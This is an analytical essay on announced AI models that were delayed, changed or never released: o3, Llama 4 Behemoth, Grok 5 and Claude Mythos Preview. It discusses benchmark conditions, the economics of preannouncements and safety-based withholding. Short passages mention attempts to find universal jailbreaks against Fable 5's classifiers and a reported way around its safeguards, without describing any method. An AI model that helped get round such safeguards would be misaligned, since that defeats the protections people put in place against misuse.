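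As of early December 2026, xAI has not released Grok 5. There is little doubt that the model is late rather than cancelled or replaced, because Musk still talks about it and a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator refers to its training at the Colossus II data centre. Musk has repeatedly given dates for Grok 5 and missed them, but those dates make it far easier to follow than Behemoth, which Meta stopped talking about.

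### Whether another model can keep the promise

Question 2 of the test is whether another model fills the same place, and people can disagree about that. If a developer trains the model it announced but sells it under another name, most people would say that it kept its promise. Opinions will probably differ if the developer instead discards the model and uses what it learned to build a better one. It helps to separate three standards that people may have in mind.

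Under the name test, a developer keeps its promise only if it releases a model with the announced name. Anyone can apply the test on the day of release. Its weakness, already seen with Grok 5, is that a developer can attach the promised name to whatever model it has ready.

Under the weights test, an announced model counts as released only if customers get the same trained model that the developer announced. Nearly every previewed model fails a strict version of this test, because developers keep training a model after they have shown it, which changes the weights. A more sensible version requires only that the released model be built from the same base model. Outsiders can rarely check this, since most developers do not publish weights or say which base model a product uses.

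Under the value test, a company keeps its promise if customers can get at least the promised capability for no more than the expected price, regardless of the model's name or weights. This is probably closest to what most customers care about. The test needs a deadline, however, because AI gets cheaper so quickly that some later model will satisfy almost any promise. For example, nobody would say that Anthropic kept a promise from 2024 by launching the much cheaper Claude Opus 5 two years later.

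These tests give different verdicts on the same models:

| Announced model | Name test | Weights test | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, as released in April 2025 | Kept | Kept if further training is allowed | Disputable |
| o3, if OpenAI had followed the February plan | Broken | Possibly kept | Probably kept |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Broken | Broken | Broken for anyone who wanted the weights |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Broken | Unknown | Kept, about five months late |
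| Grok 3.5 | Broken | Unknown | Probably kept by Grok 4 |
| Grok 5 | Open | Cannot be applied | Open, with no price given |

The two rows for o3 show how much the tests' results can differ. Under the February plan, customers would never have seen a product called o3, but they might have had its weights inside GPT-5. They would also have had them on good terms, since Altman was promising unlimited use of GPT-5 even to free users, as Nolan reported. OpenAI's April release satisfied the name test, but the weights had changed by then. Altman said that the company had improved o3 since the preview, but the released model scored lower on at least one of the benchmarks that OpenAI had shown in December, so the table calls the value test disputable.

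Meta released Maverick on the same day in April 2025 that it previewed Behemoth, so Maverick cannot be the larger model that people were told to expect. Maverick does contain some of what Behemoth had learned, because Meta trained it partly on Behemoth's outputs while Behemoth was still training, and reported "substantial quality improvements" as a result. Since anyone can download Maverick, one could argue that Behemoth's abilities reached the public in another form.

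The argument is weaker when it rests on reused methods. If reusing methods were enough to keep a promise, hardly any developer could break one, because engineers learn something even from a failed training run. Meta, for example, wrote that it had rebuilt its reinforcement learning system to cope with Behemoth's size, and that this made training about ten times as efficient as in previous generations. It may well have used that system again.

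Which test applies should probably depend on what the announcement said. Anthropic announced 3.5 Opus as the top tier of a price list and published nothing about the model itself, so customers could fairly expect a better model at about the old Opus price. They got one in May 2025, and the remaining complaint is the delay. Meta and OpenAI had published scores for particular models still in training, so readers could fairly expect those models, with some allowance for further training. OpenAI met that expectation, but Meta never released its model.

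Musk has promised little about Grok 5 apart from its name, its size and its superiority, so the weights test doesn't apply and xAI can pass the name test whenever it likes. His claim of superiority has shrunk. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, but a year later he predicted only that it would beat Claude Opus 5.5. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", but four months later he conceded that even Grok 4.8 was no match for the current Opus. Anthropic already sells Claude Fable 5.2, which belongs to a class above Opus, so Grok 5 could arrive in February, beat Opus 5.5 as Musk predicted, and still fall short of his original promise.

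## When the released model is not the one that was shown

A developer can keep its promise under the name test and still sell customers a model quite different from the one it showed them. OpenAI did this with o3. The company has confirmed that the o3 it previewed in December 2024 and the o3 it released in April 2025 are different models. The two scored very differently on the benchmark that had made the preview famous.

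### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people but were very hard for language models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on private puzzles. GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

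ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, ran the preview itself on 100 unpublished puzzles, using two compute settings that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the system scored 75.7% at low compute, with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% at high compute, with 1,024 samples. Both runs used roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for an answer.

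ARC Prize now estimates that the attempts cost $26 per puzzle at the low-compute setting and $4,560 at the high one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. By this estimate, the whole high-compute run cost $456,000. The public leaderboard had a limit of $10,000, so only the lower score qualified, though many people remember the higher one.

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the o3 that customers could buy:

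| Model | Setting | What the setting controls | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | High compute | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low | Brief reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium | Longer reasoning | 53% |

The table's low-compute scores, 76% in December and 41% in April, are not directly comparable because "low" means something different in the two tests. In December it described how many attempts the system made, while in April it was a setting customers can choose that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Neither April setting corresponds to either December setting.

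OpenAI had also changed the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences that the company confirmed:

- The released o3 is a different model from the one that ARC Prize tested in December.
- It accepts images, while the preview handled only text.
- Customers cannot give it as much computing per question as the preview had.
- OpenAI had included 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles in the preview's training. It did not train the released model on them directly, though that model had probably seen some of them online.
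- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other products.

The training puzzles are published for training and do not appear in the test, so OpenAI did not cheat by using them. But practising on similar puzzles gives a model an advantage. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version without this practice, and so could not tell how much the practice had helped.

So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much each contributed to the lower scores. In December, 172 times as much computing raised the preview's score by only 12 percentage points, which suggests that the number of samples explains a fairly small part of the gap, though going from six samples to one could hurt more than going from 1,024 to six. Epoch AI's *o3-pro*, a page in the research institute's database of models, lists scores of 61% for the released o3 and 59% for o3-pro, a more powerful variant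 from June 2025. Even the more powerful variant did not come close to the preview's six-sample score, so the training data or the model itself probably mattered too.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 on its high setting, but the result is hard to compare with the preview's 88%. The model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were mostly for the easier puzzles.

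The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller overall. ARC Prize's list does not include this. ARC Prize wrote on X that the released "compute tiers" were smaller than the version it had tested, which may mean only that they used less computing per question.

OpenAI defended the released o3 as a better product. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said on a livestream that the company had optimised o3 for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, and that this could cause "disparities" on benchmarks. This defence is reasonable as far as it goes, since hardly anyone would pay thousands of dollars and wait 14 minutes for the answer to a puzzle. The released o3 disappointed people only in comparison with its preview, and it was the strongest public model that ARC Prize had tested by then.

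### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. When OpenAI previewed o3, other models were solving less than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for the preview, The Decoder reported. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

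Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), it may have let the model use more computing power, and it used a different question set, with 180 problems from November 2024 rather than Epoch's 290 from February 2025. Epoch also limits the number of tokens a model may use on each problem. It raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly reached it, but it does not say whether o3 had been one of them.

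Differences in computing power probably explain much of the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, notes that OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch's. If that lower score came from more ordinary settings, the released o3 may have been about as good at these problems as the preview was under similar conditions. The gap on this test, unlike the one on ARC-AGI-1, could be almost entirely due to setup.

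OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems and had the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the time of the preview, and later conceded that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Accepting a company's own reported score takes a good deal of trust when the company holds the answers. But the released model's low score is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems too.

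Even an honestly reported 25% would have been hard to interpret. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some of the problems turned out to need few ideas and were unexpectedly simple for AI, which outsiders could not know because they could not see the problems. Its author's only remedy was to wait for a model's release and personally try it on a few problems, which outsiders cannot do with a preview.

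### The Llama 4 Maverick that topped rivals on a leaderboard

A released model can differ from the one that was shown even when little time separates them. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a model with almost the same name was already on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. It ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed that the model on the leaderboard was the Maverick they could download.

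Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that it consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons, which voters evidently liked. AI News reported that the version Meta released ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

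Accounts differ on how badly Meta behaved. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores, according to Neowin. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* reports that Zuckerberg later admitted that Meta had optimised the leaderboard version for the test. The two statements are compatible if the executive was denying something narrower, such as training on test questions.

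Meta's conduct seems more misleading than OpenAI's. People knew in December 2024 that they could not yet use o3, so they had some reason to expect changes. Someone who saw Maverick on both the leaderboard and the download page had much less reason to suspect that the two versions differed. But the Maverick discrepancy was much easier to investigate. Meta had published the released model's weights, so LMArena could add that version and compare the two, whereas outsiders have never been able to rerun the o3 preview.

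LMArena changed its rules after the episode. It now keeps a publicly released model available on its site for at least two weeks after listing it, so that users can check the ranking against their own experience. This would help someone notice that a listed model behaves differently from the one they downloaded.

### What a preview score measures

A preview score is evidence that some system reached a certain result under certain conditions and at a certain cost. ARC Prize ran the o3 preview on puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, which gave good evidence that a machine could solve most of them. OpenAI's FrontierMath score was weaker evidence for the same kind of claim, because OpenAI ran the test itself and did not describe the conditions fully enough for Epoch to reproduce them.

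Customers cannot infer from an unreleased model's score how well the product will perform, because the developer may later give it less computing power, retrain it or tune it for other purposes. They cannot infer the release date either. OpenAI never sold the December system, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost of running it, first from the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and later from that of o3-pro. The figure of $4,560 per puzzle is what the run would have cost at another product's rates, and is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent.

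The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark made up of small interactive games, using two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost. The setup alone can evidently produce a 37-point difference. The o3 preview and the released o3 differed by about as much on ARC-AGI-1, so that gap does not by itself prove that OpenAI shipped a less capable model.

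A single percentage can also omit the number of attempts behind it. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled its many FrontierMath runs, from various models, and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. No user could have got that result by asking one model once. A system that succeeds once in many tries may still be very useful to a mathematician who can check answers easily, but most customers need to know how often the first answer is right.

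Reports of preview scores would be more useful if they always included the number of attempts, the cost per task, the relevant training data, and whether customers will be able to choose the same setting. ARC Prize disclosed most of this for o3 on the first day, which made the later comparison possible. ARC Prize's testing policy now caps a run at $10,000 and bases costs on retail prices. A repeat of the 1,024-sample run would exceed that cap many times over.

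### How soon public models caught up

OpenAI's customers got the preview's level of performance about a year later, from a different model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives its Pro version a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize verified the score and put the cost at $11.64 per task, in a post quoted by Willison. That is roughly 390 times cheaper than the preview's high-compute run, though the price given for that run involved guesswork. A forecaster would have been badly wrong to expect 88% from the released o3, but right to expect it from some public model within a year.

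Public models also passed the preview's FrontierMath score in 2025. OpenAI reported 31.0% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Epoch measured 38% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The test setups differed, but all three scores are well above the preview's 25%.

As of late 2026, the best scores in Epoch's database are 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. It ranked first among the 107 models that Epoch tracked at its release, and Epoch AI's *o3* now lists it as 83rd of 240.

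FrontierMath has changed too much for an exact comparison. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That month Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The o3 scores that people argued about in 2025, 25% for the preview and 10% for the released model, both came from the version with the errors.

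## Why developers announce models and then do not ship them

When a developer announces a model that it never releases, it usually makes the announcement months before deciding to drop the model, when nobody knows how the model will turn out. By the time it makes that decision, it has test results and running costs to consider, so the lack of a release does not show that the announcement was a bluff.

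### What a company gains by announcing early

Economists have studied early announcements, or preannouncements, since at least the 1980s. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed products that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones, as with operating systems. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who need a product today buy the old one, because the new one is not out yet.
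2. Each purchase adds to the old product's installed base (the people who already use it), which makes the old product more attractive to the next buyer.
3. When the new product arrives, its first users give up compatibility with almost everybody else. Many people therefore stay with the old product even if the new one is better.
4. An early announcement persuades some buyers to wait. The old base grows more slowly, and the new product starts with customers who are ready to move.

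Farrell and Saloner concluded that a preannouncement can be critical to an innovation's success, but that its overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, partly because a switch to the new product can leave users of the old one stranded.

In *Vaporware*, Levy (1996), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked when a company would gain by lying about a release date. He imagined two firms with similar products, one of which will release an upgrade in period 3, 4 or 5. Buyers do not know which period. They move to the upgrading firm one period before they expect the upgrade, and they pay more than the product costs to make. A firm whose upgrade is due in period 5 can therefore profit by announcing it for period 3.

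How much firms lie depends on how much buyers trust them. If buyers start out trusting and stay fairly trusting after a missed date, all three types of firm announce an upgrade for period 3. If one missed date would ruin a firm's credibility, the firm with the period 4 upgrade tells the truth, because it would otherwise be without buyers' trust in the period when it needed it. The slowest firm still lies, because the customers it gains by lying keep it ahead even after buyers find out. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm "cashing in on its reputation" for honesty. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) also treats preannouncements as cheap talk that can still convey something about a product's quality when the firm has a reputation to protect.

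Musk's dates for Grok 5 do not fit this strategy very well, because he has missed so many dates that he has little reputation left to exploit. Optimism seems a more likely explanation.

Announcements can also discourage rivals from building a competing product. TechTarget calls this "strategic vaporware" and gives the example of Project Astra, an AI assistant. Google unveiled Astra in May 2024 and in June 2026 still described it as a research prototype with a limited number of testers. Two years as a prototype is weak evidence that Google announced Astra to discourage rivals.

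Investors are a third audience. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) compared preannouncements with share price movements. Investors rewarded announcements that came with evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored those that a company could easily take back. By that finding, Meta's scores for Behemoth should have impressed investors more than Anthropic's "later this year" would have. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed a deadline for introducing a product and found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average.

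The main drawback of announcing early is that customers may stop buying the company's current products. This is called the Osborne effect, after a computer maker whose sales supposedly collapsed in 1983 when it talked about its next machines. Rao and Turut (2019), in *New Product Preannouncement*, add that announcing a future product also changes how customers compare the products already on sale. A firm whose current product is the weaker one can lose so much from this that it is better off not announcing. *Vaporware* (2008) compares the sales that rivals lose to a misleading announcement with those the firm itself loses. It concludes that bluffing is profitable only for a firm with a small market share and a much better product to promise, whereas the usual view had been that dominant firms bluff.

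Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that of 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995, 47% were more than three months late. That figure doesn't show how many delays came from bluffing and how many from bad planning, which was very common. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked promised features, and companies cancelled more than 30% before completion. Few of those failures can have had much to do with deterring rivals.

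### How far this applies to AI models

Much of this theory concerns a customer who buys a product once and keeps it for a while. Customers of AI models mostly pay by the token or by the month. Someone who wanted Claude 3.5 Opus in June 2024 had no reason to wait, because they could use Sonnet and switch later by changing a model name in their code and doing some retesting. An announcement therefore does little to delay purchases of rival models or of the developer's current one.

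Network effects are also weaker for chatbots than for operating systems, since a chatbot does not become much more useful when a neighbour uses the same one. Models with open weights are a partial exception. Developers share tools and modified versions built around one model family, so a team choosing between Llama and a rival in April 2025 had some reason to care whether Meta would release Behemoth.

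Frequent releases weaken the effect further. A model promised in six months competes for attention with several that will come out before it, and by the time it is late, many customers have moved on. Announcing early is therefore less useful to developers, though they also lose less if they fail to ship the model.

The audiences that still matter are those that make long commitments, such as investors and companies signing annual contracts. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one startup founder said that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. Ordinary customers probably give developers little reason to announce a model early or keep quiet about it, which would help explain why developers name future models so casually.

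### Reasons for not shipping, and the traces they leave

Developers seldom explain why they never released a model they had announced, so outsiders have to infer the reason from public evidence. Each of the common reasons should leave some evidence, but most of it has more than one possible cause.

| Reason for not shipping | What outsiders would expect to see | What else could produce the same trace |
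|---|---|---|
| Too little gain over a smaller model | No published scores, while the smaller model keeps getting upgrades | Slow post-training of a good model |
| Cost of serving | A very high price in a limited preview, then a cheaper successor | Shortage of computing |
| More value as a teacher | A smaller model that improves sharply at the same price, or a technical report that mentions a teacher | Better post-training without a teacher |
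| Fear that rivals will distil it | Filters against copying, hidden reasoning, vetted customers | Safety restrictions |
| Shortage of computing | Usage caps, waiting lists, staged launches | Cost of serving |
| Simplified product line | An open statement, and the same capability in another product | A kind description of a weak model |
| Reorganisation | Departures, a new team, a successor built from scratch | A weak model that caused the reorganisation |
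| Safety | Published test results, conditions for release, access that depends on who the user is | Marketing, or shortage of computing |

### Too little gain, at too high a price

Amodei's remarks to Fridman suggest that a large model has to beat a smaller one that keeps improving. When Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus, its new mid-range model already outperformed the old Opus and ran twice as fast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise bar for model intelligence* (2024). The best evidence that a company withheld a model because its gain was small comes from anonymous sources, who told reporters that 3.5 Opus and Behemoth had disappointed their developers.

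Whether a gain is too small depends on the price. Claude 3 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. A programming job in which the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 4,000 would cost 12 cents with Sonnet and 60 cents with a new Opus at the old Opus price.

Suppose a customer repeats a failed job until it succeeds, and checking each attempt costs *k* dollars. If a model costs *c* dollars per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, each finished job costs (*c* + *k*)/*p* on average. Suppose also that Sonnet succeeds 49% of the time, as its upgraded version did on SWE-bench Verified. At $0.12 per attempt for Sonnet and $0.60 for Opus, Opus is cheaper only if its success rate is above 0.49 × (0.60 + *k*)/(0.12 + *k*).

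| Cost of checking one attempt | Success rate Opus needs to match Sonnet at 49% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 245%, which is impossible |
| 34 cents | About 100% |
| $1 | 70% |
| $5 | 54% |
| $20 | 50% |

If software checks the answers for free, Sonnet is the better choice even if Opus is always right. If an engineer spends a few minutes on each attempt, an advantage of five percentage points is enough to justify using Opus. This calculation somewhat understates the case for Opus because it treats attempts as independent, when Sonnet will often fail again on a problem it has already failed. But it also leaves out the extra time people spend waiting for a slower model.

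So a modestly better 3.5 Opus could have been worth buying for skilled work that people check, and a poor choice for automated work in bulk. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether the first group was large enough to justify the chips. (List prices are also only a rough guide to what it costs a developer to run a model. Anthropic could have charged less.)

A high price does not by itself prevent a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, twice the price of its Opus models at the time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called it Anthropic's most expensive release yet, though Claude 3 Opus had cost 50% more. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that customers would still get a "lower overall cost per task", the same reasoning as in the calculation above. The cost of serving a model therefore convincingly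 explains its absence only if the model's gain was also small.

### Teaching, copying and computing power

A developer can benefit from a large model without releasing it, by using it to teach smaller models. But a model can be both a teacher and a product. Meta used Behemoth to teach Maverick and was planning to release Behemoth as well. A decision not to release a model therefore needs some reason beyond its value as a teacher.

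Developers may decide not to release a model they have announced because rivals could train their own models on its outputs. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues expected developers to keep a large base model to themselves, because selling it is uneconomical and "risks distillation", and to sell cheaper models distilled from it.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former research scientists at leading AI companies. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Twelve interviewees mentioned the danger of helping competitors, ten mentioned limited computing power, and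 six mentioned the spread of capabilities, including through distillation. Ten thought that the need for money would push companies towards release.

One argument for withholding a model is that chips serving customers cannot also run experiments. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1,000,000 in salaries. If that is right, a developer should ration access to its best model even when customers would pay well for it.

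These are informed expectations about future models, and they do not explain why any particular model was not released. The interviewees were a small share of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Developers' actions since then support the interviewees' worries better than their predictions. Anthropic evidently feared copying when it launched Fable 5, because it built in a filter that sends suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model. It was also short of computing power. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only the first two weeks, planned to charge subscribers separately after that, and said it would restore the model to their plans when it had enough capacity. Anthropic responded to both problems by restricting the model, but still released it.

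### Simpler menus and new managers

Altman was unusually open about why he dropped o3, saying he wanted to simplify OpenAI's product line. He quickly reversed the decision, which suggests that simplifying a product line is a fairly weak reason to hold back a working model.

A reorganisation can also stop a release, because new managers inherit promises that other people made and get little credit for finishing a predecessor's model. They may also prefer to use scarce chips for their own design. Meta's new laboratory stopped testing Behemoth and later released Muse Spark, and Musk rebuilt xAI while Grok 5 was overdue. The evidence in both cases is mostly timing, and the cause may run the other way. Meta reorganised after Llama 4 disappointed people, so a weak model may have led to both the new management and the missing release.

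### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with its decision to withhold it, and had never promised to sell it. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before allowing this, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before. In tests, the model then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave these skills as the main reason for restricting access. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, had not required the restriction.

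In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available and would first test new safeguards on an Opus model. The wider access it said it hoped for was therefore to a level of capability rather than to a particular model, so only the value test can show whether Anthropic kept its word.

Access widened over the next two months. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations had the preview. Many of the organisations added later maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

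On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for distillation and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass these to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

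Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, still without an explanation, and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). A model may therefore be missing because of a government order, which was easy to identify in this case because Anthropic published a statement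 the same day.

Anthropic released successors to Fable and Mythos in September and again made Fable public while restricting Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

### Giving defenders a model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models this kind of head start as a three-player game to examine whether it protects anyone. An AI lab moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. The lab can also release the model to both at once or to neither. Defenders and attackers then race over software flaws.

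The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each player's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has. In the study, an attacker's weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit is 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview.

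A step with a weekly chance of 26% takes about four weeks on average (1 divided by 0.26). Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving aside the attacker's option of copying a patch, gives these average times:

| Who has Mythos Preview (everyone else has Opus 4.6) | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
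| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. Only a head start puts the defender in front. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and hardly changes the defender's welfare. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab does best by giving defenders a 24-week head start, which brings the frequency back down to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the success rates within their margins of error, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on which pair of models they compared.

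The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days. The study assumes that attackers want only to do damage, that each side can see exactly how far the other has got, and that there are at most three flaws to compete over. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results and other documents. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

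How much a lab loses by waiting matters even more. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which a limited head start is the best policy. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls from 24 weeks to 12. The game also leaves out rival labs. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in week five, attackers no longer need this one, and most of the benefit of waiting disappears.

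Anthropic's gap of nine weeks was much shorter than 24 weeks. But the model does not account for safeguards, and Fable 5 came with classifiers meant to stop attackers from using its hacking skills. If the classifiers work, the defenders' head start did not end in June, but it would end as soon as somebody broke them. This may be why a reported jailbreak worried the US government so much.

### Caution and self-interest

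There is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about Mythos Preview. Outsiders confirmed the model's skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, as Landolt and colleagues relate. Willison, who did not have access himself, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic also named a condition for wider access and granted that access after working on the safeguards. According to Axios, OpenAI has a similar system, giving only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills.

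Most of the evidence for mixed motives comes from Anthropic's own publications. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with detailed test results, the kind of evidence that investors rewarded in Prasad Mishra and Bhabra's study. Anthropic's own policy did not require it to withhold the model, so it could choose when to release it. Mythos Preview was also expensive. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, and Anthropic still did not have the capacity to keep it in ordinary subscriptions, so it probably could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

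The restrictions developers choose help distinguish these motives. When Anthropic was short of capacity in June, it limited Fable 5 by subscription plan and let anyone pay for more. In April, it had limited Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. A company that merely lacked chips could have set a high price or a quota, and would have had no reason to restrict what customers did with the model. Safety therefore probably determined who got Mythos Preview, though the publicity and the shortage of chips made that decision much easier.

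## What a missing release says about capability

Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, so outsiders did not have to guess how capable it was. Outsiders usually have much less evidence. When a developer does not release a model it announced, some people conclude that the developer could not make it good enough, and a few also conclude that AI progress in general has slowed.

### From one missing model to a stalled field

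The pessimistic argument has four steps, and each can fail.

1. A developer announced a model. Sometimes it did not, and people are treating a leaked code name as a promise. In 2024 the public learned about Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, from reporters and not from OpenAI.
2. The model never appeared. It may have come out under another name. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.
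3. It never appeared because it fell short. Developers also hold models back because of cost, safety or a shortage of chips.
4. It fell short, so the whole field has stalled. A single model tests one way of building models at one company. Other companies may be doing better, and so may another team in the same building.

People who make this argument tend to focus mostly on the third step, looking for evidence that a particular model disappointed. They usually give the fourth step only a sentence, even though it matters far more.

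### The scaling debate of November and December 2024

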